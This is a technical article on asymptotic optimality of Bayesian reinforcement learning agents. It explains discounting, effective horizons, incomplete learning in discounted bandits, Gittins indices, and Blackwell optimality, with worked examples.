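# Asymptotic optimality of Bayesian agents and the effect of discounting

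## Agents, discounted value and what it means to be optimal in the long run

Asymptotic optimality is a standard for judging agents that must learn about their environment while acting in it. Such an agent cannot act perfectly from the first step, because it needs time to find out which actions yield the most reward and loses some reward in the process. The standard therefore requires that, as time goes on, the reward the agent can still expect approaches what an agent with full knowledge of the environment could expect from the same point. The topic belongs to decision theory and to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards.

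A Bayesian agent starts with a set of environments it considers possible, gives each one a weight, and picks the actions that look best on the weighted average. It often fails to become optimal in the long run, even though this average already accounts for what the agent might learn by exploring. Whether it succeeds depends on which environments are in the set and, less obviously, on the discount function, which weights rewards according to when they arrive. Much of the general theory comes from Marcus Hutter and from Tor Lattimore and Jan Leike, who worked with Hutter at the Australian National University.

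### The agent and its environment

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) takes its setting from Hutter's earlier work. At each time step t = 1, 2, 3, ..., the agent takes an action and receives an observation, each from a finite set, together with a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy assigns a probability to each next action, given any possible history. An environment assigns a probability to each next observation and reward, given any possible history and action.

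These definitions do not require an environment to repeat itself or to allow recovery from a mistake. They include Markov decision processes and bandits as special cases. In a Markov decision process, the model used in most of reinforcement learning, the latest observation contains everything that matters for the future. A bandit is a simpler model, a row of slot machines that each have fixed odds, and the agent only chooses which lever to pull.

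The true environment, μ, belongs to a finite or countable class M of environments. The agent knows M but not which member is μ. Requiring M to contain μ is a substantive assumption, though Leike considers it a weak one when M is as large as the set of all computable environments.

Before the first step the agent gives each environment ν in the class a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. The Bayes mixture ξ is the weighted average of all the environments: the probability that ξ gives to a stretch of observations and rewards, for given actions, is the sum of w(ν) times the probability that ν gives to it. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight into a posterior weight,

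w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h),

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities of the observations and rewards in h, given the actions in h. Suppose that a single lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 in environment A and with probability 0.4 in environment B, and that each has prior weight 1/2. The mixture gives probability 0.6 to a payout. One payout lifts the weight of A from 1/2 to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3, and a second lifts it to 0.8. If an environment gives probability zero to something that then happens, its weight drops to zero at once and stays there.

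The choice of prior is open. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proposes weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν, so simpler environments get more weight. With this prior and a class that contains every computable environment, the Bayesian agent is AIXI, Hutter's model of a universal learner.

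### Discounted value and the effective horizon

A discount function is a sequence of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, … with a finite sum. Write Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + … for the weight still to come at time t. The normalised value of a policy π in an environment ν, given the history up to time t, is

V_t(π, ν) = (1/Γ_t) × the expectation of γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + …,

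where π chooses the actions and ν supplies the rewards from time t on. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value. A constant reward of 0.7 has the value 0.7 at every time.

Dividing by Γ_t makes values at different times comparable. It does not change which policy is best at any one time, because it rescales every policy's value by the same number. Under geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t, with γ = 0.95, the remaining weight Γ_t is about 10^(−21) at step 1,000. Without the division, the values of the best and worst policies would differ by no more than that, and every agent's value would converge to the optimal value simply because the remaining discounted reward shrinks to zero. With the division, the value at time t becomes (1 − γ)(r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …), which has the same form at every step.

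The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value in the mixture ξ. The value of any policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, with the posterior weights:

V_t(π, ξ) = the sum over ν of w(ν | h) · V_t(π, ν).

The agent chooses the policy with the best average value across the possible environments, rather than picking the most likely environment and acting on that alone. This policy may well include experiments, if the expected gain in later reward makes up for the reward lost by experimenting.

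How much value an agent loses by wasting a step depends on the discount function. The value at time t is a weighted average of the next reward, which has the share γ_t/Γ_t, and everything after it. Under geometric discounting this share is always 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.95 a wasted step can lose up to 5 percent of the value at any time. With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the remaining weight Γ_t is 1/t and the share is 1/(t+1). A wasted step can then lose up to half the value at step 1, but at most 1 percent at step 99.

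The effective horizon expresses this as a length of time. It is the smallest number of steps h for which Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t is at most ε, so all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight falls within the next h steps. If two policies agree for that long, their values differ by at most ε. Setting ε = 1/2 gives the half-weight horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) tabulates this horizon for several discount functions. The table below also includes a discount function from Leike, e^(−√t)/√t, and ignores rounding to whole steps.

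| Discount function γ_t | Remaining weight Γ_t | Half-weight horizon at time t | At t = 100 | At t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 0.95^t | 20 × 0.95^t | constant | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 2e^(−√t) | about 1.39√t + 0.48 | 14.3 | 139 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | t | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/(t ln² t), from t = 2 | about 1/ln t | about t² | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

Under geometric discounting, the half-weight horizon is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). Hutter notes that an agent with γ = 0.95 cannot or will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, however old it gets. For the discount e^(−√t)/√t, the condition Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t = ε becomes √(t+h) = √t + ln(1/ε), and squaring gives h = 2√t · ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)². Leike's table omits the factor 2. The discount 1/(t(t+1)) belongs to a family of power discounts t^(−β) with β above 1, whose horizons all grow in proportion to t. The half-weight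 horizon is about 0.4t for β = 3 and about 1,000t for β = 1.1.

Hutter finds a linearly growing horizon appealing because nobody has to fix a time scale in advance, and adds that people seldom plan ahead for more years than about the number they have already lived. A fixed horizon, whatever its length, is too short for some tasks. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess.

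### Why the weights belong to dates and not to delays

In the definition above, the reward at step 500 has weight γ_500 whether the agent is planning at step 1 or step 499. Economists more often use sliding discounts, where the weight depends on the delay until the reward. The two schemes can look similar but lead to different behavior.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) begins with a familiar finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. An agent that applies the weights 1/(t(t+1)) to delays reverses its preference in the same way. It gives a 31-day delay 94 percent of the weight of a 30-day delay, so at first it prefers the $110. But it gives a one-day delay only a third of the weight of no delay, so 30 days later it takes the $100. If the agent applies the same weights to dates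 instead, day 31 always has 94 percent of the weight of day 30, so it still prefers the $110 when day 30 arrives.

An agent that keeps changing its plan can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent may collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and keeps growing without ever reaching 1. An agent that values only rewards from the current step and the next will plan to wait one step and then collect. At the next step it makes the same plan again, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An agent with geometric discounting at γ = 0.95 waits three steps and collects 4/5.

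Their main theorem is that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if the weights it uses at each later time are a rescaled copy of its original weights over the remaining steps. The condition is necessary because one can always build an environment that offers a choice between two rewards at different dates, with their sizes set so that the original weights make the agent indifferent. Any later change in the ratio of the two weights then makes the agent prefer one of the rewards. A sliding discount meets the condition only if its weights are geometric, because moving one step forward shortens every delay by one, and this must multiply all the weights by the same factor. The economist Robert Strotz had found this in the 1950s for continuous time.

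Normalised value meets the condition, since dividing by Γ_t is such a rescaling. An agent can therefore become more farsighted with age without abandoning its plan. Leike points out that if a Bayesian agent follows the policy that is optimal in the mixture before the first step, that policy is still optimal in the posterior mixture at every history the agent reaches. So a Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring is following the plan it had from the beginning.

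### Three ways for the gap to close

Let D_t be the highest value that any policy could achieve in the true environment from the history at time t onward, minus the value of the agent's own policy from that same history. D_t lies between 0 and 1, and it is random because the history depends on chance. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined a strong and a weak standard for deterministic environments; the versions below allow for chance.

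- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** in every environment of the class, D_t goes to zero with probability 1.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** in every environment of the class, the running average (D_1 + … + D_t)/t goes to zero with probability 1.
- **Asymptotic optimality in mean:** in every environment of the class, the expectation of D_t goes to zero.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) notes that convergence in mean is equivalent here to convergence in probability, which means that the probability of a gap larger than any fixed ε > 0 goes to zero. They are equivalent because the gap never exceeds 1.

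A gap of 1/t at every step satisfies all three definitions, and strong optimality always implies the other two. A gap of 1/2 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero everywhere else, satisfies only weak optimality. By step 1,024 there have been eleven such gaps, and the running average has fallen to about 0.005 and continues towards zero. But the gap itself keeps returning to 1/2, and because it is deterministic, its expectation does not converge either. Leike gives a policy that behaves in nearly this way. In a bandit whose two levers give rewards of 0 and 1, it pulls the bad lever only at the powers of two. With geometric discounting, the gap at those steps is at least 1 − γ, although the regret, the undiscounted reward lost so far, grows only logarithmically.

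For an agent to be optimal in mean but not weakly optimal, its mistakes must be improbable but long. Suppose time is divided into blocks, the n-th running from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1) − 1, and each block is bad with probability 1/n, independently of the others. The gap is 1/2 throughout a bad block and zero otherwise. The expected gap in block n is 1/(2n), which goes to zero, so the agent is optimal in mean. But the probabilities 1/n have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 infinitely many blocks are bad. Each block is slightly longer than all the time before it, so the running average of the gap is at least 1/4 at the end of every bad block, and weak optimality fails.

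Neither standard implies the other, and each allows infinitely many serious mistakes. Weak optimality limits the share of time they take up, while optimality in mean limits their probability. Lattimore and Hutter concede that the weak definition looks "somewhat more arbitrary" than the strong one. They could have required the number of serious mistakes to grow more slowly than log t, for example, but they chose the most lenient condition of this form that still seemed to make sense.

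All the definitions measure the gap from the history the agent has actually reached, so past losses do not count. An agent that has walked into a trap, a low-reward region it cannot leave, counts as optimal from then on because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and regard it as unavoidable. Hutter's older notion of a self-optimizing policy, in its discounted form, instead requires convergence on every history, not just those the policy itself produces.

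### What an agent learns from its own actions

Bayesian agents do have one guarantee that holds for any class and any discount function. It rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* frames it in terms of two observers who start with different beliefs and watch the same stream of data forever. Their probability distributions are P and Q, and P is the true one. If every event that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, then with probability 1 their forecasts of the entire future converge in total variation, which means that their largest disagreement about the probability of any future event goes to zero.

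A Bayes mixture meets the condition. For any policy π, the mixture ξ contains the true environment μ with positive weight w(μ), so ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. Any event that is possible under μ is therefore possible under ξ, and the theorem applies. Since a policy's value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, the values of π under ξ and μ differ by at most the total variation distance between the two forecasts. Hence V_t(π, ξ) − V_t(π, μ) goes to zero with probability 1 on the histories that π produces. This is called on-policy convergence. Hutter proved convergence in mean for the Bayes mixture, and Leike strengthened the result to convergence with probability 1. If the horizon is bounded, accurate forecasts of the next few steps are enough, but a growing horizon requires accuracy ever further ahead, which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem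 also guarantees.

The guarantee covers only the policy that the agent follows. The agent learns the value of its own policy, but another policy may have a much higher value. If the agent underrates that other policy, it has no reason to follow it and so never sees the evidence that would correct the error. Optimality also requires accurate estimates of the value of other policies.

A small example shows that the error can last forever. A safe action always pays 1/2. The class contains two environments, one in which a second action always pays 1 and one in which it always pays 0. As long as the agent takes the safe action, both environments assign the same probabilities to everything it sees, so the posterior weights stay at their prior values. The agent also predicts its own rewards perfectly. If the second action actually pays 1, the gap is 1/2 at every step, and the agent fails to meet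 any of the three definitions.

Whether a Bayes-optimal agent tries the second action depends on its prior and its discount. A single trial would reveal which environment it is in. Let p be the prior weight of the environment where the second action pays 1. Under geometric discounting, a trial is worth p + (1 − p)γ/2, against 1/2 for playing safe forever, so the agent tries only if p exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). At γ = 0.95 this threshold is 4.8 percent. An agent with p = 1 percent therefore plays safe at the first step, and because its beliefs and horizon then stay the same, it never tries the second action. Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), one wasted step loses a shrinking share of the remaining value, so the same agent plays safe only until about step 196 and then tries the second action.

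## A discounted bandit player who settles on the worse arm

A bandit has no traps, because every arm (lever) is still available at the next step and a player who has chosen badly can always switch. A Bayes-optimal player with geometric discounting may still pull the worse arm forever. Each time the player tests another arm, it gives up a fixed share of the remaining value, and at some point it no longer expects to learn enough from a test to make up for that loss.

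### When one trial is worth its cost

The calculation at the end of the previous section, for a safe action paying 1/2, extends to a known arm that pays any amount c between 0 and 1. The untried arm again pays 1 forever with probability q and 0 forever otherwise. A failed trial sends the player back to the known arm one step late, so a trial is worth q + (1 − q)γc, against c for never trying. It is Bayes-optimal only if

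q > c(1 − γ)/(1 − γc).

For c = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.091 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. The threshold is higher when the known arm is better. For example, with c = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the player tries the other arm only if q is above 0.47.

The threshold falls towards zero as γ approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient player makes the trial for any given positive q. But the threshold is positive for every γ below 1, so there is always some positive q at which a player with that γ never does. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) remark in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that Bayesian agents can fail in this way even when the class is finite, every environment is deterministic and every prior weight is positive. Enlarging the class does not prevent this, since AIXI can also stop exploring even though its class contains every computable environment.

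### Bad luck on a noisy arm

In that example the player settles on the worse arm only if the prior is pessimistic. If the arm is noisy, a few unlucky pulls can lead a player without a pessimistic prior to make the same mistake.

Let the unknown arm pay 1 with a fixed probability θ, its rate, and 0 otherwise. The prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the known arm again pays c = 0.5. The player starts with the unknown arm because its expected payoff is also 0.5 and pulling it yields information. If the first n pulls all pay 0, the expected rate is 1/(n + 2), and the posterior probability that θ exceeds any x between 0 and 1 is (1 − x)^(n+1).

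The exact value of another pull depends on everything the player might do afterwards, but an upper bound is easy to find. Suppose that someone tells the player the true rate, free of charge, right after the next pull. This cannot make the player worse off. From then on the player earns the larger of θ and c, which on average is c + (1 − c)^(n+2)/(n + 2); the second term is the integral of (1 − x)^(n+1) from c to 1. One more pull is therefore worth at most

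(1 − γ)/(n + 2) + γ[c + (1 − c)^(n+2)/(n + 2)].

If this is less than c, the player must quit. Rearranged, the condition is

γ(1 − c)^(n+2)/(n + 2) < (1 − γ)(c − 1/(n + 2)).

The left side is the most that the information could add to later reward. The right side is the reward the player expects to lose on the pull. At γ = 0.9, the two sides are 0.0375 and 0.0167 after one failure, so the bound does not yet rule out another pull. After two failures they are 0.0141 and 0.025, so the player must quit. At γ = 0.99, the player must quit after four failures.

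Here too, a player who quits the arm never returns to it, because neither the posterior nor the horizon changes afterwards. If the arm's true success rate is 0.9, the first two pulls both fail with probability 0.01, and the first four all fail with probability 0.0001.

| γ | Opening failures that force the player to quit | Probability of these failures if the true rate is 0.9 | Player's probability that the abandoned arm is better | Expected gain per step, by the player's beliefs, from knowing the rate |
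|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.01 | 12.5% | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.0001 | 3.1% | 0.0026 |
| 0.999 | 7 | 10^(−7) | 0.39% | 0.00022 |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 10^(−10) | 0.049% | 0.00002 |

The probabilities in the third column are lower bounds on the chance of getting stuck, because the player may quit sooner than the argument requires, or after a mixed record of successes and failures. A stuck player earns 0.5 where 0.9 was available, a gap of 0.4 at every later step. At γ = 0.9 the expected gap therefore never falls below 0.004 once the first two pulls are over, and the player fails all three definitions of asymptotic optimality. (A uniform prior covers a continuum of rates and not a countable class, but a fine grid of rates would give the same result.)

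With the discount 1/(t(t+1)), the player would return to the noisy arm, as in the deterministic example, even if testing it takes many pulls, because m pulls starting at time t use up only a share m/(t + m) of the remaining value.

*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) gives an example in which a whole population gets stuck. Commuters choose between a road with a known delay of 1/2 and a road that has a delay of 1 with unknown probability and otherwise none. Their prior on the second road equals a uniform prior after two failures. Fudenberg and He note that if the discount factor is below 1/3, every optimal commuter takes the known road forever; the bound above extends this to any discount factor below 16/17, or about 0.94. Traffic causes the delay on the second road, so the commuters never learn that the road would have no delay when nobody else uses it.

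### The Gittins index

So far, one of the two arms was known. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that, under geometric discounting, a player with several unknown arms can split the problem into a separate one for each arm. Without this result, the problem looks much harder than with one unknown arm, because the value of testing one arm seems to depend on what the player believes about all the others.

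Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, define an arm's index by imagining a choice between that arm, in its current state of knowledge, and a known arm that pays a fixed amount. The player should pull the unknown arm if that amount is very low and take the sure payment if it is very high. The Gittins index is the amount in between at which both choices are optimal. By their optimality theorem, a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an arm with the highest index. The theorem assumes that the arms are independent and that only the arm the player pulls can change state.

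For the deterministic arm above, the index is the value of c at which q exactly equals the threshold, which gives

index = q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

With q = 0.1, the arm's expected payoff is 0.1 whatever the discount, while its index rises from 0.1 at γ = 0 to 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and 0.92 at γ = 0.99. The difference between the index and the expected payoff is the value of being able to stay with the arm if it turns out well and leave if it does not. The index rises with γ because what the player learns can improve payoffs only in later steps, and those steps count for more when γ is higher.

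A noisy arm with a uniform prior has no such simple formula. Scully and Terenin point out that the posterior can take infinitely many forms, so the index has to be approximated in practice. The index of a fresh arm is at most 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), or 0.76 at γ = 0.9, by the bound from the previous subsection. For a lower bound, suppose the player pulls the arm once, then keeps it forever after a success or switches forever to a known arm after a failure. At γ = 0.9, this plan does as well as always pulling the known arm when that arm yields 0.636 per pull, so the index is between 0.636 and 0.76.

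*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) describes an arm's Gittins index as the price per round that a rational learner should be willing to pay to play the arm until a stopping time the learner chooses. Lattimore also stresses that the index rule is Bayes-optimal in general only under geometric discounting. With a finite number of undiscounted rounds, for example, it can be suboptimal.

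The index also shows how a player gets stuck when both arms are unknown, because an arm's index stays fixed while the player pulls the other one. Suppose the true rates are 0.9 and 0.7, both priors are uniform, γ is 0.9, and the player begins with the better arm. The first pull fails with probability 0.1. If it does, the bound puts the better arm's index below 4/7, and the player moves to the other arm.

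The index of that second arm is never below its expected rate, because the player could keep pulling it. After s successes and f failures, the expected rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is at least 4/7 whenever 3s − 4f is at least 1. Each pull raises 3s − 4f by 3 with probability 0.7 and lowers it by 4 with probability 0.3, so it rises on average. A standard bound for random walks gives a probability of at least 0.26 that it stays at 1 or more from the first pull on. So with probability at least 0.026, the player pulls the better arm once and never again.

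### The theorems on incomplete learning

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) defines complete learning as identifying the better arm with probability 1 over an infinite run of pulls. This requires the player to pull each arm infinitely often. Several theorems show that optimal discounted players generally do not pull both arms infinitely often.

An optimal player of a discounted bandit can have a positive probability of never settling on the best arm. The economist Michael Rothschild first proved this in 1974 for two arms that each either succeed or fail, in a model of a seller who does not know the demand for a product and treats each possible price as an arm. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram extended the result in 1992 to many arms and general distributions of rewards, provided that the prior for each arm has finite support, meaning that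 the player considers only finitely many possibilities for it. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, then gave a simple proof for the discounted multi-armed bandit that covers both earlier results.

The player's beliefs converge even when the player is wrong. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) showed that, for a wider class of discounted problems, beliefs converge under general conditions, but the limit need not be concentrated on the truth.

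These theorems depend on the arms being independent. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied arms whose expected rewards all depend on one unknown number Z. Arm i pays a_i + b_i·Z plus noise, and the player knows a_i and b_i. If no b_i is zero, every pull gives a noisy measurement of Z. The average of these measurements converges to Z whatever the player does, and an optimal player ends up on the best arm with probability 1. Adding an arm with b_i = 0, whose expected reward is known, in general makes learning incomplete again because, as in the two-armed examples above, the player can settle on an arm that gives no information about the others.

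Correlation between the arms can keep even a very patient player from trying the better one. In an example by Fudenberg and He, each pull of arms A and B pays 0, 1/2 or 1. The player is 90 percent sure that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0, and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over all possible pairs of reward distributions. In fact A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1. An optimal player never tries B at any discount factor below 1, whereas in the deterministic example a patient enough player always tried the other arm. If the player's main guess were wrong, A would very probably soon pay something other than 1/2, so the player does better to keep pulling A and wait for that signal. Because A always pays 1/2, the signal never comes, and each pull makes the player surer that B always pays 0.

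### Whether the player has made a mistake

A defender of the Bayesian player can reply that the player made no mistake. In the deterministic example with c = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.09, refusing the trial forgoes 0.5 with probability 0.09, an expected loss of 0.045. Making the trial loses 0.05 with probability 0.91, an expected loss of 0.0455, so the player refuses. Similarly, after two failures on the noisy arm, the player gives a probability of only 1 in 1,000 to a success rate of 0.9 or more, and expects that even being told the rate would add no more than 0.016 to the value.

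Fudenberg and He prove a general bound of this kind. They compare the optimal player with one who pulls every arm m times and then always pulls the arm with the best average. This second player loses a share of the value of order m(1 − γ) to testing, and errors in the averages reduce the reward by about 1/√m per step. Setting m near (1 − γ)^(−2/3) balances the two losses and keeps their total to at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/3). The optimal player loses no more than this on average over the player's own beliefs, and the bound holds after any history. The bound shrinks slowly, falling tenfold only when 1 − γ falls a thousandfold.

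An expected loss this small also means that the player could learn the truth with almost no expected loss. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, Easley and Kiefer (1989) showed that, for any ε > 0, some policy within ε of the optimum lets the player learn every parameter that the data can identify. They add that other policies within ε behave very differently in the long run. This is unsurprising because discounting gives later rewards so little weight. At γ = 0.9, everything after the first 100 steps accounts for about 0.00003 of the initial value. A player who follows the optimal policy for those 100 steps therefore loses at most that much, as judged at the start, whether they then test every arm at ever longer intervals or never test again.

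The defence is correct about the player's decision, but asymptotic optimality is a different standard. The small expected loss is an average over the prior, whereas asymptotic optimality requires the gap to close in every environment of the class, including those to which the player gives little weight. The player can lose 0.4 at every step forever in one of these environments with little effect on the average. Researchers have long disagreed about which standard matters more. Jacko describes one school of bandit research, going back to Herbert Robbins, that puts complete learning first and considers the player's earnings along the way second. The school of Gittins uses the discount factor to determine how much learning is worth.

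### Learning without discounting

Without discounting, this failure disappears. Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, considered arms that succeed or fail, with independent rates drawn from a common prior that meets a mild regularity condition. He proved that as γ approaches 1, the optimal policy tends to the rule of least failures, which pulls the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties in favour of the arm with the most successes. Under this rule, a few early failures don't rule out an arm permanently, because the player returns to it once the other arm has failed more often, which eventually happens unless the other arm never fails. Jacko concludes that learning is complete in the undiscounted case and lists the belief that the Gittins index always leads to incomplete learning among the myths of the field.

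A player can learn completely and still earn less than the maximum. The rule keeps the numbers of failures nearly equal. An arm with rate 0.9 fails on average once in ten pulls and an arm with rate 0.5 once in two, so the player keeps pulling the worse arm two times out of every twelve. The long-run average reward is 0.83, although the player can identify the arm that pays 0.9 from the data. A player who followed this rule forever would therefore fail to achieve even weak asymptotic optimality.

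No player with γ below 1 follows the rule of least failures forever. According to Jacko, Kelly distinguished three stages in an optimal discounted player's behavior: the player first gathers information by following the rule, then increasingly departs from it, and finally pulls a single arm forever. Greater patience lengthens the first stage and makes a wrong final choice less likely. For priors such as the uniform one, Fudenberg and He prove that the expected loss goes to zero as γ approaches 1, whatever the true rates are, but at any fixed γ there is still a chance of ending on the worse arm.

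## Reward sequences on which discounted and average reward disagree

The three definitions of asymptotic optimality use discounted value, but the figure of 0.83 for the rule of least failures was an average over all steps. The two measures can disagree even when there is nothing left to learn. A fixed policy in a fixed deterministic environment produces a single sequence of rewards, and Hutter compares the measures on such sequences. The average reward at step m, (r_1 + … + r_m)/m, is computed from past rewards, while the normalised value at step t depends on future ones.

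### Three sequences of zeros and ones

The average of the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … tends to 1/2. Under geometric discounting, the value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + γ) before each 1, and γ/(1 + γ) before each 0. At γ = 0.9, the value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474, so it has no limit. A higher γ brings the two values closer together, but they differ for every γ below 1.

Longer runs make the swing much larger. Suppose the sequence consists of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average still tends to 1/2, because each run is short compared with everything before it. The 50th run ends at step 1,275 with the average at 0.490, and the 51st raises it only to 0.510. But the geometric horizon eventually fits inside a single run. At γ = 0.9, the 51 ones in the 51st run hold 99.5 percent of the weight remaining when the run starts, so the value is above 0.995 there and below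 0.005 at the start of the zeros that follow. Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), half the weight remaining at the start of the 51st run is spread over the next 1,276 steps, or about 20 runs, and the value converges to 1/2.

If the runs double in length (1, 2, 4, 8, …), the average has no limit either. Each run is about as long as everything before it, so the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3. The value under the discount 1/(t(t+1)) swings between the same two numbers. At the start of a run, half the weight falls on that run, a quarter on the next and an eighth on the one after, so alternate runs together carry either 2/3 or 1/3 of the weight. The value does converge under the discount 1/(t ln² t), because the horizon of that discount grows like t² and the number of runs between t and t² keeps increasing.

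| Rewards | Average | Value, geometric with γ = 0.9 | Value, 1/(t(t+1)) | Value, 1/(t ln² t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | swings, 0.474 to 0.526 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | swings, 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings, 1/3 to 2/3 | swings, 0 to 1 | swings, 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

### When one limit implies the other

Hutter's theorems cover every discount function whose weights never increase. They depend on the ratio Γ_t/γ_t, the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used the current weight. This ratio behaves much like the effective horizon. It is 1/(1 − γ) for geometric discounting, t + 1 for the discount 1/(t(t+1)), and about t ln t for 1/(t ln² t).

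- If the ratio grows linearly or faster and the average reward converges, the discounted value converges to the same limit.
- If the ratio grows linearly or more slowly and the discounted value converges, the average reward converges to the same limit.
- If both limits exist, they are equal, however the ratio grows.

For power discounts, whose horizons grow linearly, the average therefore converges exactly when the value does. In the examples, the average can converge only if each run is short compared with the time before it. A horizon proportional to that time then covers many runs, so the value converges too. Conversely, the value can converge only if the runs are short compared with the horizon. If the horizon is at most proportional to the elapsed time, the runs are also short compared with that time, so the average converges.

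The first implication follows from writing the value at step t as a weighted sum of the averages up to steps t, t + 1, t + 2 and so on, minus a multiple of the average up to step t − 1. If all these averages are within ε of their limit, the value is within (1 + 2tγ_t/Γ_t)ε of it. For the discount γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the factor multiplying ε stays below 3. For geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, it is 1 + 0.2t, so at step 1,000, averages within 0.001 of their limit only guarantee that the value is within about 0.2 of it.

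Neither growth condition can be relaxed. For any non-increasing discount that violates one of them, Hutter constructs a reward sequence on which one limit exists and the other does not. The weights also have to be non-increasing. Under the discount [2 + cos(π√(2t))]/t², the weight dips in the middle of every run of ones in the second sequence above, and the value converges to about 0.34 although the average converges to 1/2. (Hutter's figure, 1/2 − 1/π or 0.18, is the limit for 1 + cos instead of 2 + cos.)

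### A discount that reverses a ranking

These theorems apply two measures to the same rewards. When an agent chooses between reward sequences, its discount can make it prefer the one with the lower average, even if it knows the environment perfectly. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, adapts an example from Sridhar Mahadevan in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops. The printer loop takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 5 at the end, an average of 1 per step. The mail loop takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 20 at the end, an average of 2 per step.

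Two rounds of the printer loop take as long as one round of the mail loop. Discounted to the time of the first printer reward, the two printer rounds are worth 5 + 5γ⁵ and the mail round is worth 20γ⁵. The agent therefore chooses the mail loop only if γ⁵ > 1/3, or γ > 0.8027. Mahadevan had put the threshold at 0.75. At γ = 0.7, the normalised value is 0.43 for the printer loop and 0.25 for the mail loop, so the agent repeats the printer loop forever. It satisfies all three definitions of asymptotic optimality because its gap to the optimal discounted value is zero at every step, but it receives only half the mail loop's average reward.

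### Blackwell optimality

In this example, every γ above 0.8027 leads to the same choice. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1, now called a Blackwell-optimal policy.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. It is enough to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. The value of each policy solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are equal either everywhere or at only finitely many points. Above the largest of these points, over all pairs of policies and all states, the ranking of policies in each state stays the same, so a policy that is optimal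 for one γ in that range is optimal for all of them. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that the same reasoning splits the whole range of γ into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy.

Below the last crossing, the ranking can change back and forth. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another gives 6 after one step and −8 after two. The second action is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only for γ between 1/4 and 1/2. They also show that with enough states, the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times, so making an agent somewhat more patient may lead it to choose a policy with lower average reward.

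A third action in the example is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which equals 1 at γ = 3/4 and is less than 1 for every other γ. An agent with γ exactly 3/4 may therefore choose it, even though the immediate reward is optimal for every γ ≥ 1/2. To exclude such ties, Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In this example, the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

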